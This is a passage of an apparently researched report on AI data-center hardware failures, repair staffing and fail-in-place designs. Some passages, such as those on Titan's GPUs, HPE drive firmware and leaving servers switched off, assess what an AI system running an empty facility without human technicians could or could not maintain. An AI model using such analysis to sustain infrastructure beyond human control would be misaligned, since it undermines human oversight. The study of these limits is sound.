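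Titan's record also shows that a low early failure rate is weak evidence of later reliability. In its first two years, Titan had 0.3 failures per 100 GPUs annually. Delta's A100s had a similar rate, 0.36 replacements per 100 GPUs annually, but their data end after two and a half years, about the age at which Titan's failures began to climb.

### Survival by position

Heat made the corrosion worse. Each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs. Cold air entered from below, and the GPUs in the lower cages warmed it before it reached the top cage.

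Height made a difference even within the bottom cage. After six years, over 90% of the lowest GPUs there were still working, compared with a little over 60% of the highest, judging by the survival chart in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) used a neural network trained on the Titan data and found that GPUs in the top cage did worse than those in the bottom one for both main types of failure.

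Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* also links failures to how the scheduler assigned jobs. GPUs were more likely to fail in locations the scheduler used to fill gaps between large jobs. This is consistent with idle GPUs also corroding, since current alone could start corrosion and extra work added heat.

These survival figures may be somewhat too high. The study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which stops counting a GPU when someone removes it in working order and assumes it would have failed at the same rate as those that stayed. But Titan's operators deliberately removed the GPUs most likely to fail. Comparing GPUs in similar positions corrects for part of this bias, but probably not all.

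### Old and new GPUs

More than 30,000 GPUs served in Titan over its life. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) divides them into an old batch, installed before January 1, 2016, and a new batch, installed later. The old batch had 19,319 GPUs, more than the machine could hold at once, because it included some early replacements. In that batch, 3,093 GPUs failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 lost contact with their server. Together, these 4,220 failures made up 22% of the batch. The share would have been larger if Oak Ridge had not removed many other GPUs before they failed.

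GPUs lost contact most often when they were about three and a half years old. Double-bit errors peaked near that age and again later. Min and colleagues suggest that the double-bit errors may have had two causes, the first perhaps the same one that made GPUs lose contact.

Very few GPUs in the new batch failed, and most locations had no such failures. That is hard to reconcile with the rate of one failure a day among new GPUs, which would have added up to about 700 by the time Oak Ridge retired Titan in August 2019. The daily rate comes from a simplified example about scheduling, so it was probably rounded up. The new batch was also younger. Its oldest GPUs had run for little more than three and a half years when Titan shut down, so the comparison can't show how often they would have failed later.

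### Working around bad GPUs

Titan's users adapted before the replacements were complete. Some ran smaller jobs to lower the risk of getting a bad GPU, and others requested one or two extra servers and set their jobs to restart automatically. Among jobs on 10,000 servers or more, the share that used GPUs fell from 58% in 2015 to 42% in 2016, then rose to 78% in 2017, according to Wang and colleagues.

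Replacing half of the GPUs did not immediately help the largest jobs. The new GPUs were scattered through the machine, so a large job still got many old ones. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job would fail every 11 hours on average with 4,000 old GPUs, every 57 hours with 4,000 new ones, and every 18.5 hours with 2,000 of each. They considered grouping the new GPUs together, but moving GPUs was impractical, and the old ones would have failed even faster in hotter positions.

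In July 2017, Oak Ridge changed the order in which its scheduler handed out servers, so that large jobs got new GPUs first. In simulations, this gave large jobs 33% more time on the reliable GPUs. After the change, most failures fell on smaller jobs for several months in a row.

An AI system in control of an empty facility could do all of this remotely. It could also learn from failure records that hot and old GPUs fail first, and run them cooler to slow the corrosion. But it could not have replaced the 9,500 GPUs. People could replace them only because spare units still existed and a manufacturer could make more.

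### Drives that stopped at a fixed hour

In November 2019 the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation (3 years, 270 days and 8 hours) because of an error in their firmware, the software built into the drives. Neither a failed drive nor its data could be recovered.

An overflowing counter probably caused the failures. A signed 16-bit counter of operating hours can hold values only up to 32,767, so it would overflow at hour 32,768. In March 2020 HPE warned of a separate error that made other drives fail at 40,000 hours.

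Storage systems usually keep enough extra data to survive the loss of one or two drives in a group. This works well against independent faults, because technicians can replace a failed drive long before the next one fails. But drives installed and switched on together would reach 32,768 hours of operation at the same time. In the beta-factor model, β is close to 100% for this fault, and the group loses all its data.

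HPE's firmware update prevented the failure if operators installed it in time, which they could do remotely. After the deadline, they needed new drives and a backup to recover. An AI system running a facility alone would have had to learn of the error before the first drives failed, or find it by examining the firmware. It would then have needed a corrected version that the drives would accept, and many drives accept only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature.

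Meta had a less sudden firmware problem in its 32,000-GPU job. Salpekar and colleagues report that an error switched some drives into read-only mode, so they could no longer save new data. Software detected the affected servers and removed them from the job. Even if this error had caused every interruption in the drive and PCIe device categories, that would be 152 on about 4,000 servers in ten weeks. Spare servers could cover such a loss for a while. A firmware update could protect the drives that still worked, but a drive stuck in read-only mode may need replacing.

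### Intel's Atom C2000

From 2013, manufacturers put the Atom C2000, a small Intel processor, in network switches, storage systems and low-power servers. In January 2017 Intel disclosed a design fault that could stop the chip from producing a clock signal, and without that signal the device could stop working or fail to start. Weeks later, the network company Cisco warned customers about a clock component that could begin to fail after about 18 months of use. Cisco did not name the supplier, but its description matched Intel's.

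No software update could restore the signal. Manufacturers had to modify the circuit board or replace it with one that had a corrected chip. A fault like this could seriously disrupt an AI cluster even though the chip does no AI computation, because a switch that can't start disables all its links. If every switch in one layer of the network had the same control processor, working GPUs across the whole cluster could lose contact with one another.

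### What remote action can prevent

| Case | Type of cause | When units failed | Could remote action have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's solder | Material | From the start | No |
| Titan's resistors | Material, made worse by heat | Over several years | No, but cooling could slow it |
| Atom C2000 | Design | From about 18 months | No |
| HPE drives | Firmware | At exactly 32,768 hours | Yes, with an update before then |
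| Drives in Meta's job | Firmware | During a ten-week job | Probably, for drives that still worked |
| Loss of power or cooling | Environment | Within minutes | Sometimes, if no equipment is broken |

Firmware faults are the easiest to fix remotely, but updates can also make many machines fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart properly until someone went to the machine. Careful operators therefore try an update on a few machines first and wait before installing it everywhere.

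Material and design faults are more dangerous to an unattended facility because software can only avoid the broken parts. They also tend to appear late. The Atom chips began failing after about 18 months and Titan's GPUs after about two and a half years, far longer than any test before delivery.

### Fleets of identical machines

AI clusters are especially exposed to shared faults. A company often buys tens of thousands of GPUs of one model within a few months. The boards may contain parts from the same production lots, and the servers run the same firmware. Synchronous training also puts nearly the same load on every GPU, so they heat up, cool down and age together.

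Parts of the same age can fail at around the same time even if they share no defect. Suppose a part lasts eight years on average, with a standard deviation of one year. If a company installs the whole fleet at once, about two thirds of the parts fail seven to nine years after installation. If it spreads the purchases evenly over eight years, about an eighth of the parts fail each year.

Operators can limit the risk by buying from several suppliers or production lots, and by storing copies of data on drives of different ages. They can also look for failures that cluster by age, firmware version or location. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommends collecting detailed data from the whole system to detect such problems early. Mixing GPU models is harder, because few companies make suitable chips and the fastest GPUs have to wait for the slowest in synchronous training.

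A facility with nobody inside could still vary the age of its servers by leaving some switched off and starting them years later. Their operating-hour counters would stand still, and their chips would avoid most of the wear from heat and current. This would have protected spare drives from HPE's error until long after the others had failed. It might not have fully protected Titan's resistors, because sulfur in the air can attack silver without any current. The facility would also have less computing power at the beginning.

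## What technicians do and how many are needed

Software can find a faulty server and take it out of service, but someone usually has to replace the broken part. It is hard to tell how many people a large AI site needs for this, because most published staffing figures are forecasts and they count different groups of workers.

### One repair, from alarm to return

*SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes how Microsoft automated much of the repair process on a cluster of up to 2,144 AI accelerators. The accelerators were a new type and failed often. At first the cluster had 5.52 disruptions a day on more than 1,600 accelerators, or roughly 120 per 100 accelerators per year. Most other clusters with published figures had 10 to 30.

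The repair process begins when monitoring software detects that a job has stopped or slowed. The software compares readings from the job's servers to find the one that differs from the rest. Fixed rules identify known faults, and a language model searches the data for the cause of unfamiliar ones. The software then blocks new work from the faulty server and restarts the job on healthy machines. A reboot may fix a software fault. If the hardware is broken, the software opens a repair ticket with its diagnosis. Microsoft's cloud division then takes the machine out of service and starts the repair.

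A technician then typically confirms the fault, fetches a spare part, shuts down the server, swaps the part and checks that the server recognizes the new one. Some repairs go straight to the vendor, as IBM's failed GPU boards usually did. xAI's *Associate Data Center Operations Technician* (2026), a job posting for its Memphis site, lists answering repair tickets, tracking spare parts and helping to return broken equipment to vendors, both in and out of warranty. The manufacturer repairs or replaces returned equipment, which helps restock spares.

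A server has to pass a set of tests before it can rejoin the cluster. Microsoft added the tests because many jobs were failing within their first 5 to 20 minutes, which suggested that some servers were already faulty when the jobs started.

Microsoft's cluster doesn't have to wait for a broken machine to be repaired, because the cloud division can supply a different one in the meantime. Automation cut the average time to detect a fault and test the replacement machine from 55.5 hours in March 2025 to 5 hours in August. Both figures assume that a replacement is available immediately. The paper also reports a drop from 116 hours to 12, which may include the wait for a replacement. The length of the repair depended mainly on the accelerator supplier's service schedule, which automation couldn't speed up.

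By July, software could restart 98% of the jobs that hardware failures had stopped, up from 43% in March. Like Meta's and Reflection's figures, this one does not cover repairing the broken machines.

### Remote and on-site work

| Kind of work | Possible remotely | Needs someone on site |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and cables | Diagnose faults, reboot, update firmware | Replace parts, clean fibers, lay cable |
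| Cooling and power equipment | Read sensors, change temperatures, start a spare pump | Replace filters, bearings and batteries, repair leaks |
| Vendor specialists | Analyze logs, supply new firmware | Repair GPU boards, chillers and switchgear |
| Security and deliveries | Watch cameras, lock doors, order parts | Patrol the site, unload trucks, pack returns |

Apart from a few robot trials, software does the diagnosis and people do the lifting.

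Server and cable work takes the least training. The xAI job requires a high school diploma, the ability to lift 35 pounds (16 kilograms) and a willingness to work in tight spaces and at heights of up to 50 feet. Oracle (2026) plans to train technicians for its New Mexico site in 12 weeks, without requiring a college degree. An electrician or a chiller mechanic usually needs years of training.

Some jobs exist only because other people work at the site. SpaceXAI's *Sr. Manager, Data Center Facilities*, another posting for the Memphis site, describes a separate organization of managers, supervisors and technicians who maintain the offices, support buildings and grounds. Much of that work would be unnecessary if nobody worked inside, so a site's total staff is a poor guide to how many people are needed to keep the computers running.

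### Staffing forecasts for Abilene

The forecasts for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, differ by a factor of more than 17. Stargate is a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and others. The site has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and gentic.news puts its GPU count at 450,000. The table uses those totals except for the first phase, which had a planned capacity of 200 megawatts and would hold about 75,000 GPUs at the same density.

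| Jobs | What the figure means | Jobs per megawatt | GPUs per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Minimum in the agreement with the city | 0.05 | 7,900 |
| About 100 | Forecast for the first phase | 0.5 | 750 |
| 357 | Number promised under a tax agreement | 0.3 | 1,260 |
| 400 | Forecast for all eight buildings | 0.33 | 1,125 |
| 1,000 | Oracle's forecast for the finished site | 0.83 | 450 |

Bloomberg reported the first two figures in January 2025. The minimum of 57 covers full-time jobs, which must provide at least 1,600 hours of work a year and health insurance to qualify, according to Quartz. Business Insider's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025) gives the 357 figure for two developers, Crusoe and Lancium. Lancium had agreed to the 57, so the other 300 may be Crusoe's share.

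The forecast of 400 jobs comes from the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025), which projected at least 50 per building. The figure of 1,000 comes from Oracle's representatives, as reported in Hunt, McAfee and Walden's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). Oracle (2025) had earlier forecast nearly 1,700, but that included an expansion next door that Microsoft has since taken over, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

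Fifty-seven people could hardly run the whole site. Filling one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,800, so each position needs about five people. A staff of 57 could therefore keep 11 or 12 people on site at a time, fewer than two per building.

None of these figures is a count of people at work. Oracle's *AI Data Centers* put the Abilene site at 75% of its total capacity in late 2026, and construction should end in 2027.

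Contractual minimums probably underestimate staffing, because a developer has a reason to promise only the jobs it is sure to deliver. Oracle plans about 1,500 long-term jobs at its New Mexico site but has to provide only 775. The forecast was 750 until Oracle doubled it in January 2026. In the Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*, a spokesperson said that AI data centers need "a much larger team" for their electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment. Forecasts, however, may be too high, because companies use them to win public support and tax breaks.

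Oracle's rule of thumb is more than 1,000 permanent employees per gigawatt, according to Blockchain News. Microsoft seems to expect fewer. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) quotes its forecast of "hundreds" of long-term jobs at a 2-gigawatt site in Pecos, Texas, which would be fewer than 500 per gigawatt.

Staffing can also be estimated from floor space. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, cites industry representatives as saying that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers. At that ratio, Abilene's 4 million square feet would need 800. AI halls may need more people per square foot because they pack far more power and cooling equipment into the same space.

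### Actual headcounts

Microsoft had 325 employees across all of its Texas data centers, according to an April 2024 company report cited by Bloomberg. It expected to have 791 workers there by the end of 2026, but that figure includes contractors, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The largest headcount for an AI site comes from Memphis, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) built its Colossus cluster. In 2026 the company put its local workforce at almost 3,000, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*. The newsletter measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, counts 770,000 GPUs in three data centers and a gas power plant of 1.2 gigawatts. If the plant's capacity roughly matches the power the site uses, the ratios are

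3,000 / 1,200 = 2.5 employees per megawatt
770,000 / 3,000 = about 260 GPUs per employee.

That is three times as many people per megawatt as Oracle forecasts for Abilene. But SpaceXAI is still building in Memphis, generates most of its own power there, and has not published a breakdown by job. The 3,000 probably include many people who will leave when construction ends.

Older figures for Memphis are much lower. In June 2025 a state senator who supports the project put the workforce at about 300 employees and 1,100 contractors. *Imported talent, local pollution*, published in the newsletter oligarchwatch, found no firm evidence for those numbers and could identify only 99 employees online in early 2026. Many technicians have no public profile, so 99 is almost certainly too low.

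### How many technicians the repairs require

No operator gives a full count of its technicians, so the best way to estimate GPUs per technician is from the number of repairs. Interruption data suggest one to three physical repairs per 100 GPUs per year. For Abilene's 450,000 GPUs, that is 4,500 to 13,500 repairs a year, or 12 to 37 a day. At Alibaba's failure rate, failed links between servers and switches would add about eight repairs a day.

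If each repair takes four hours of labor, the site needs 80 to 180 hours of repair work a day, or about 29,000 to 66,000 hours a year. At 1,800 hours per person a year, that requires 16 to 37 technicians, or one for every 12,000 to 28,000 GPUs.

This is a minimum because it leaves out flapping links, most of the faults that never stop a job, and the installation of new equipment. Just keeping one technician in each of the eight buildings around the clock would take about 40 people. In 2025, when most of the Abilene site was still under construction, Data Center Dynamics counted at least 35 openings for technicians there, along with openings for three site leads and a physical security manager.

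Even if the true number is several times higher, only a small part of a large site's workforce replaces broken server parts and cables. A few dozen people could keep up with thousands of failures a year if they had the parts.

### Contractors and manufacturers

Many of the people who keep a data center running work for outside companies. A typical data center in Virginia has 50 workers, about half of them on contract. Microsoft estimates, as quoted by oligarchwatch, that each building has about 50 "full-time employees and vendors". Counting only employees could therefore miss half of the people in the building.

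In Memphis, xAI used subcontractors from Introl, a Chicago company, to sort, label and lay the cables that connect the AI hardware. Some of the workers came from other states. A site may bring in similar crews again whenever it adds or replaces a large amount of equipment.

A site's staffing figures don't include specialists who visit a few times a year, although a chiller or a UPS may depend on them. They also don't include the manufacturer's workers who test a returned GPU board or build its replacement. On Microsoft's cluster, these outside workers affected repair time more than the local staff did, so more technicians on site would not have shortened it much.

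If the local technicians left but deliveries and vendor visits continued, the vendors' crews could take over some of the repairs. If deliveries stopped, the technicians could make repairs with the spares they had, and then with parts taken from dead servers. If nobody could enter the site, it would lose both its technicians and its deliveries.

### The shortage of technicians

Operators are finding it harder to hire. In the 2026 Uptime survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of 607 operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. A third had trouble keeping staff, and 28% had lost people to competitors.

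Operators most often reported skills gaps in electrical work and among junior and mid-level operations staff (38% each), followed by mechanical work (34%). In 2023, 25% reported a gap in electrical work. Donnellan and colleagues link the increase to the construction of very large data centers, which compete for electricians in regions that already have too few. Experienced senior staff are also retiring.

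Junior and mid-level operators change jobs most often, according to the Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025). About two thirds of respondents who served other companies' data centers said staff shortages at those companies had caused delays or disruptions.

The shortage gives operators a reason to automate, but software cannot yet do the work that is hardest to staff. An electrician's work on switchgear is much harder to automate than diagnosing a failed server.

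### Trust in automated control

Donnellan and colleagues also asked operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system that had been adequately trained on past data.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predict maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment settings, such as cooling temperatures | 35% | 31% |
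| Arrange staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Change the configuration of mechanical or electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Most operators would accept AI as an adviser but wouldn't let it control the equipment. Their trust in AI fell slightly for several tasks between the two surveys, and the share who expected it to reduce human error fell from 51% to 40%.

These answers are opinions about a hypothetical system, and most of the data centers surveyed are not AI clusters. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change as operators try specialized tools, because many operators now judge AI by reports about consumer chatbots.

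Microsoft already lets software remove servers from its cluster without human approval. The stakes are lower there, since a wrong decision idles one healthy server for a few hours, while a wrong command to a circuit breaker could cut power to a whole hall. Low trust in AI also doesn't show that it would do the job badly. In an emergency, an operator might hand over control that it would normally keep.

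### Outages caused by staff

Workers cause some outages, as they did at CME and in Daejeon. Nobody has published a reliable rate of staff errors for AI data centers. The closest figure comes from Uptime's survey, in which 89% of operators thought better management could have prevented their outage, up from 80% in 2024. That figure also includes outages caused by skipped maintenance and by settings that were wrong from the start.

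An unstaffed data center would have no repair accidents, and Microsoft's sealed underwater data center provides some evidence that servers can benefit from being left alone. But errors made before the staff left would remain. For example, an incorrectly set up transfer switch might go unnoticed until the grid failed and the generators didn't take over.

The larger problem is that once a backup takes over from a failed unit, it can't serve as a backup again until someone repairs or replaces that unit. Suppose a hall has two cooling pumps but needs only one, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a year. If staff replace a broken pump within three days, the chance that both are down at once is about 1 in 6,000 per year. Without repairs, the chance that both have failed is 1% after one year and 17% after five.

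Suppose staff also have a 1% chance each year of stopping the cooling by mistake. The staffed and empty halls are then about equally likely to lose cooling in the first year. Over five years, the risk is about 5% with staff and 17% without, and only the staffed hall has someone to restore cooling.

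## Designs that leave broken machines in place

In most data centers, operators install a few more pumps and power supplies than they need and rely on technicians to restore this spare capacity after each failure.

Fail-in-place design assumes that nobody will repair a broken part. Software switches the part off, and the remaining parts do the work. The broken part stays in place, sometimes for the rest of the machine's life. The aim is graceful degradation, in which each failure removes only a little capacity.

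How little depends on the size of the unit that software has to switch off. Suppose 1% of GPUs die each year, the middle estimate from the field data, and nobody replaces them. After five years, 95% of the GPUs still work. But if one dead GPU takes its whole eight-GPU server out of service, the share of servers still running is only

0.99^(8 × 5) = 0.67, or 67%.

The same number of GPUs failed in both cases. The 28-percentage-point difference consists of working GPUs that sit idle because they share a server with a failed one.

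### From storage bricks to Hyrax

In the early 2000s, researchers at IBM's Almaden laboratory built a storage system called IceCube from 27 identical bricks stacked in a cube. Each brick held 12 hard drives, a processor and a network switch. A technician could not easily reach a brick in the middle of the cube, so the design left failed bricks in place. Software kept extra copies of the data on other bricks and routed traffic around the failed ones.

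Storage suits this approach because one copy of a file is as good as another. A server that runs customers' programs is harder to keep in use, because each program expects a certain amount of memory at a certain speed. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft solved this problem for ordinary cloud servers.

A typical server of this kind has at least 24 memory modules, six solid-state drives and six fans. Microsoft used to take the whole server offline when one of them failed, and about 2% of its servers were waiting for repairs at any time. Half of the repairs took more than three days, and the slowest 1% took more than 190 days. Yet in one generation of servers, more than 65% of repair tickets were for parts that the server had several of.

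With Hyrax, the server first moves its customers' programs elsewhere and restarts in a diagnostic mode to find the faulty part. If a memory module has failed, Hyrax changes a BIOS setting so that the processor ignores that module. If a drive has failed, Hyrax deletes its serial number from the list of drives that share the server's data and turns off its port. If a fan has failed, the other fans can cool the server, so Hyrax only changes the monitoring software to stop reporting the failed one. The server must pass a load test before it returns to work. Hyrax switches off at most two parts of each kind and requests a repair if a third one fails.

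Switching off some memory modules can slow access to the rest. A processor normally spreads data over all its modules so that it can read from many of them at once. On the server that Lyu and colleagues studied, this gave a bandwidth of 114 gigabytes per second. With one of the larger modules off, the remaining modules no longer matched, and half of the memory ran at 76 gigabytes per second and another 12% at 19. With two modules off, a program whose data was in slow memory could lose up to 82% of its bandwidth.

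Hyrax keeps a map of the fast and slow regions and gives the slow ones to small programs. A program with two processor cores can't use more than 19 gigabytes per second anyway. In tests with two modules turned off, programs of every size got within 1% of the bandwidth they would have had on a healthy server.

Lyu and colleagues simulated 66 clusters over six years, using records of real failures, and found that Hyrax cut the number of repairs by 50 to 60%. Some of the reduction came from combining repairs, since a technician who opens a server can replace everything that has failed in it. These visits took about 15% longer, so technicians' time on server repairs fell by less than the number of repairs, about 48%. The simulated clusters needed 75% fewer replacement memory modules, 50% fewer drives and 40% fewer fans. When the paper came out, Microsoft had run Hyrax for only a few months, on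 some of its clusters and for a few kinds of part.

Hyrax can't help when a server loses its motherboard or its only network card. Microsoft also had about a dozen recalls of defective batches of parts in three years, and Hyrax would have been an effective response to only one.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that data centers will still need repairs, because the capacity lost over six to ten years without them would cost more than most new data-center designs could save. This conclusion is about cost, and a facility whose owner could not make repairs would keep running at reduced capacity even if that were uneconomical.

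An AI server has fewer parts to spare than a cloud server, and most training software requires all eight of the server's GPUs to work. Spare memory rows inside the GPU can compensate for some small faults, but larger ones require support from the software that runs the job.

### Checkpoints and spare servers

The oldest such help is the checkpoint. Saving one takes time, so a job that saves too often wastes time on saving, while a job that saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure. Epoch AI gives the share of time lost as

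L = c/t + gλt/2

Here c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t is the time between checkpoints, g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate of one GPU. The first term is the time spent on saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average strike halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when

t = √(2c / gλ).

Saving a checkpoint in the Llama 3 run took about 2.5 seconds. The job failed about every three hours (1/gλ = 11,000 seconds), so the best interval is

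√(2 × 2.5 × 11,000) = 235 seconds, or about 4 minutes.

The job loses 2.1% of its time at that interval. The formula leaves out the restart, which can take more time. Epoch AI estimates that reloading a checkpoint at this scale takes about five minutes, which is another 2.7% with a failure every three hours. On 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every half hour, the loss from reloading would be 17%.

Software can save checkpoints faster by copying each GPU's data into the memory of other GPUs instead of onto drives. Epoch AI calculates that this would take 0.3 seconds. Google used a similar method to train its Gemini models. The copies disappear if the whole cluster loses power, so the job still needs occasional checkpoints on drives.

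A checkpoint is useful only if there are healthy machines to load it onto. Epoch AI's example is a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, of which 20 fail every hour. If each failed server returns or gets a replacement within a day, the cluster needs 20 × 24 = 480 spares, about 0.4% of its servers, to keep the job at full size indefinitely. If no server ever comes back, the same spares last

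480 / 20 = 24 hours.

That is the worst case, because a reset clears most failures. If 10 to 30% of failures need a physical repair, as the evidence from Meta and IBM suggests, the cluster permanently loses two to six servers an hour and the spares last three to ten days. Either way, a small spare pool runs out unless repaired or new machines keep refilling it. After that, the job must run on fewer servers, which ordinary synchronous training can't do without stopping to reorganize.

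### Training that drops the failed group

Salpekar and colleagues developed a method at Meta that lets a job continue while part of it is missing. They tested it on about 98,000 H100 GPUs, divided into 12 groups of 8,192 called replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, which takes about 20 seconds, the replicas combine their gradients (the changes to the model calculated from each replica's data) and all apply the same update.

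In ordinary synchronous training, one dead GPU stops all 12 replicas. With Meta's method, the other 11 wait 60 seconds and then continue without the failed replica, which gets a replacement for the broken machine and restarts. By then the others have updated the model, so the restarted replica copies the current version from one of them while they train the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step. All 12 replicas apply the same combined update, so they finish the step with identical models.

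With a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, ordinary synchronous training is productive only 44% of the time. With the new method, the whole job stops for three of those ten minutes and runs on 11 of 12 replicas for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives the 80% that it reports.

The 80% figure is also somewhat better than the test result. When the researchers shut down a replica, the job stopped for about three minutes, then for roughly another 100 seconds when the replica came back. Counting both stops, the figure is 71%. A software bug and a feature that smooths the cluster's power draw when GPUs pause together caused half of the first stop. Salpekar and colleagues fixed the bug and found a way around the power problem, which should cut the two stops to about three minutes in total, but they had not yet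 repeated the test at full scale.

Dropping replicas also changes how much data the model learns from in each step, which could harm the trained model. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. The model's scores fluctuated but ended up about the same as without failures.

The method saves time, but it uses as many replacement machines as before. If none are left, the failed replica stays out of use, and one failed GPU leaves 8,191 working ones idle. Smaller replicas would reduce the loss, but each has to hold the full model in memory, so Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

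An operator without spares could instead give up one replica and use its 1,024 servers to replace failed ones in the other replicas. At 80 failures a day, these servers would last about 13 days if no failed server recovered, or between six weeks and four months if only 10 to 30% of the failures were permanent. The operator could then give up another replica. This would work best within a building, because Meta keeps each replica's GPUs close together to avoid slow connections.

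### Spare GPUs in a rack

Nvidia's advice to use 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Every GPU in the rack connects to every switch chip, so software can replace a failed GPU with any of the eight spares without rewiring. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a technician can then swap the failed tray while the rack keeps running, which restores the full set of spares.

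Without the technician, the spares would still last for some time. The eight spare GPUs fill two of the rack's 18 trays. If 1% of GPUs fail permanently each year, a 72-GPU rack loses one about every 17 months. Even if each failure disabled a whole tray, the two spare trays would last about four years on average, until the third failure. Trays can also fail because of their processors, network cards or power parts, so the spares would run out sooner than that.

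### Serving a model with fewer GPUs

Dropping one GPU at a time is easier when a cluster serves users. *ReviveMoE* describes a method that Huawei built into its cloud service for models divided into many "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. When one of Huawei's AI chips fails, the software moves its users' requests to other chips, reconnects the remaining chips, and continues. On 80 chips this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 for a full restart.

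If the failed chip held the only copy of some experts, another chip can load them from a drive, which raises the recovery time to about 53 seconds, or the model can run without them. DeepSeek V3, a large model, lost very little accuracy when one in 32 of its experts was missing, because the software sent the text to the next most suitable expert instead. The method works even if the failed chip never returns to service, but it handles single failures, not the loss of several servers at once.

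*FailSafe* describes a way to divide attention heads evenly over the remaining GPUs. With eight heads and seven GPUs, each GPU gets one head of its own and a copy of the eighth. Each GPU then handles the eighth head for a seventh of the requests, which keeps them all about equally busy.

The system also keeps a backup of users' half-finished work in the server's ordinary memory, which survives when a GPU fails. Without the backup, the server needed more than 20 seconds to recalculate what the failed GPU had held. In tests on a server with eight H100s, the system still performed well with up to three of them not working.

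In the five-year example of a building without repairs, software like this would raise the usable share of GPUs from 67% to nearly 95%, as long as the model still fit in the memory of the remaining GPUs.

### Microsoft's underwater data center

All of these methods come from facilities where technicians worked. Microsoft's Project Natick put servers underwater, where no technician could reach them. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the company sank a larger data center off Scotland's Orkney Islands in June 2018, at a depth of 117 feet (36 meters).

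Microsoft describes a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container, with 864 servers in 12 racks. Dry nitrogen filled the cylinder in place of air. Heat exchangers passed the servers' heat to the sea, and the islands' grid supplied about 240 kilowatts of power. Microsoft planned to run the servers for up to five years without maintenance. According to Microsoft's report on the results, operators of such a data center would simply take failed servers offline and replace all the servers about once every five years.

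Microsoft raised the cylinder in July 2020 and announced that its servers had failed at one eighth of the rate of a control group on land. Its announcement gives the ratio but not the number of failures. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* supplies counts for a period of 25 months:

Underwater: 6 of 855 servers, or 0.7%
On land: 8 of 135 servers, or 5.9%.

DCD's counts give a failure rate on land 8.4 times the rate underwater, which matches Microsoft's claim. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures among 864 underwater servers, which would give a ratio of only 6.4 with the same control group. ITPro may have used the number of failures on land by mistake. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Project Natick Gen 3 Undersea Azure AZ* gives an earlier figure that fits DCD's counts reasonably well. It reports that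 the underwater servers were seven times as reliable after about 16 months, and that the control group came from the same batches.

With only 14 failures in total, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 24, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The control group lost about 2.8% of its servers a year, which does not seem unusually high, since Lyu and colleagues' optimistic failure rates for memory and drives alone come to 3.6 failures per 100 cloud servers a year. The underwater servers' rate of 0.3% a year was unusually low.

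Microsoft believes the servers in its undersea trial failed less often mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. Microsoft's slides, *Redesigning Datacenters for an Advanced Energy Future*, list three test groups at different temperatures, all in nitrogen. Microsoft would have needed another group in a sealed container of ordinary air to separate the two causes. DCD also mentions the sea's steady temperature as a possible factor.

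The result is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without anyone touching them, and may even benefit from being left alone. It is weaker evidence about AI hardware. The cylinder used less than 300 watts per server, while a single H100 can use 700 watts. The sea cooled the cylinder, so there were no cooling towers to clean, and people on shore maintained the grid and the network.

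Natick's trial was also short, at two years. Titan's GPUs began to fail in large numbers after about two and a half years, so a two-year trial would have missed the problem. A sealed container of nitrogen might have prevented these failures, since the sulfur that corroded Titan's resistors came from the air. But cables and other equipment can also release gases, and Microsoft's researchers took samples from the cylinder to find out whether they had.

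Microsoft has not built another underwater data center. Noelle Walsh, the head of its data-center division, told DCD that the project "worked" and that the company would apply what it had learned elsewhere. She gave no technical reason for ending it. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* points out that servicing is difficult because workers would have to go underwater to repair or alter anything. A sealed container also makes it harder to install newer chips, which is a drawback for a company that can hire technicians. The Chinese company Highlander has nevertheless put a commercial data center in the sea off Hainan.

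### Data centers in orbit

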